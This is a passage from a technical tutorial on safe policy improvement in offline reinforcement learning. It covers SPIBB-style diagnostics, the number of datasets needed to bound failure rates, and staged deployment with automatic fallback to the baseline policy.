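| 1,000 | about 2.5 | 94 to 95% |

With 50 trajectories, the narrowest intervals were the least reliable. Resampling single transitions instead of whole trajectories produced the widest intervals. These results come from a small finite problem with exact counts. A neural network adds approximation error that resampling may not capture.

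### Diagnostics

Some failures show up without any estimate of the return.

| Check | Sign of failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of state-action pairs in the bootstrapped set | Near 0: the method is plain DQN. Near 1: it clones the baseline | Threshold or width |
| Five or more seeds on the same dataset | Seeds prefer different actions in many states, or their values differ by more than the predicted gain | Raise the threshold or lower the budget |
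| Predicted value of starting states | Far above any observed return | Check for diverging values, then raise the threshold |
| Slightly wider and narrower similarity | The chosen actions or the sign of the estimated gain flip | Rescale the state variables or change the estimator |
| Average importance weight on held-out data | Far from 1 | Check the clone and the coverage of the data |

The first check should use held-out states. Each training record adds 1 to its own pseudo-count, so every recorded pair passes a threshold of 1 even if nothing else in the data resembles it. The share of pairs can also mislead. In the example state, half the actions are in the bootstrapped set, yet the policy can redistribute 70 per cent of the probability. If every state has exactly one well-sampled action, a large share of pairs may pass the threshold while the policy cannot change anywhere. The share of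 states with at least two well-sampled actions is therefore worth recording too. Soft methods have no bootstrapped set, so the equivalent number is the average probability the policy moves per state.

Agreement between runs with different seeds is necessary but not sufficient for deploying a policy. On the helicopter task, plain DQN failed this check, and SPIBB-DQN passed it at thresholds of 4 and above. But all runs are trained on the same records, so they can favor the same action only because a few lucky outcomes make it look good.

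Any Q-value above 10 must be wrong in the helicopter task, because the only reward comes at the end of an episode and is at most 10. A prediction somewhat above the baseline's average return is normal, since the trained policy is meant to improve on the baseline.

When checking the width, a small change can greatly change the pseudo-counts. With the helicopter's four variables, increasing the width by 25 per cent multiplies the volume covered by 2.4, so typical pseudo-counts more than double. Raising the threshold from 5 to 12 at the same time keeps the bootstrapped share about constant. If the policy still changes substantially, it depends on exactly which neighbours the estimator pools, and no choice of threshold will fix that.

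### How many runs it takes to show safety

A good mean over a few seeds gives little information about bad runs. If a method produces a policy worse than the baseline on one dataset in ten, there is a 73 per cent chance that three runs on separate datasets will all match or beat the baseline. A 10%-CVaR is meaningless for three Atari seeds, because the worst tenth is less than one run. The helicopter experiment has 30 of its 300 runs in the worst tenth, but the 300 runs come from only 20 datasets.

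To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one dataset in ten leads to a bad policy, a researcher needs 29 datasets without a failure, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. The researcher needs 299 to show the same for one in a hundred. Twenty datasets without a failure rule out only failure rates above 14 per cent. Simão and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs without a failure for Soft-SPIBB-DQN with 10,000 transitions, which implies a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, but only on the helicopter and with settings already known to work there.

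Someone with only one dataset cannot measure CVaR over datasets. The published figures can help them choose a method, but the decision to deploy a policy has to depend on that policy's results in the held-out test.

### Staged deployment

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the further a policy moves from the behaviour in its data, the harder its performance is to predict. A first deployment should therefore be small. In the example, if the new policy runs in 5 per cent of episodes and fails every time, the overall success rate falls by only 0.02. With this split, confirming the gain from 0.41 to 0.49 takes about 250 episodes with the new policy and 4,800 with the baseline.

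Stopping a test early because the results look good is risky. In experiments with a simulated hopping robot, Jackson and colleagues found "distractor" policies that had lower average returns than the best policies but higher maximum returns. Their selection algorithm became more likely to select a distractor as it tried each policy for the first time. The user should decide in advance how many episodes to run and what loss will make the system return to the baseline.

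Deployment can also provide data on states where the policy was frozen because fewer than two actions were well sampled. An action with a baseline probability of 2 per cent needs 250 visits to the state on average to gain five records. Raising its probability to 10 per cent cuts this to 50. These trials carry risk, so they should include only actions that an expert considers acceptable. The SPIBB variant that may lower the probability of under-sampled actions hinders this data collection, because an action it drops to zero gains no further records. Laroche and colleagues mention repeated data collection as a possible exception to the variant's usual advantage.

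If each new policy becomes the next baseline, the permitted losses add up. A tolerance of 0.02 per round allows a total loss of 0.1 after five rounds, so every round also needs a comparison with the original baseline.

### Checklist

1. Split the data by whole trajectories into training, selection and test sets.
2. Test the uncertainty estimator against known counts, then fix the width or ensemble size.
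3. Train several thresholds or budgets with at least five seeds each, and discard settings that fail the diagnostics.
4. Rank the remaining policies on the selection set. If the results are close, take the most cautious.
5. Compute the lower bound on the gain once, on the test set. Keep the baseline if the bound is below the tolerated loss or if too few trajectories carry most of the weight.
6. Deploy to a small share of episodes, with a fixed length and an automatic return to the baseline.
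7. Record the probability of every action taken, and try acceptable alternatives where the policy was frozen.
8. Retrain on the larger dataset and repeat the test with new held-out trajectories.
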